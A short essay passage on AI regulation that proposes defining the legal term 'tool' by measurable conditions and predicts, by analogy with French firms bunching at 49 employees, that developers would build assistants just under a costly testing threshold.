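A legislature could also keep the word "tool" and define it by measurements, much as "Level 3" is a short name for a set of conditions. Customers would have a word they could remember, and a company would lose the right to use it if an updated system no longer met the definition.

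Such a line could also change the products. French firms take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many firms with 49. If the tests were expensive enough, developers would build many assistants just under the limit and few just over it. A dip test might then detect a gap between tools and task agents that hadn't existed before the law.
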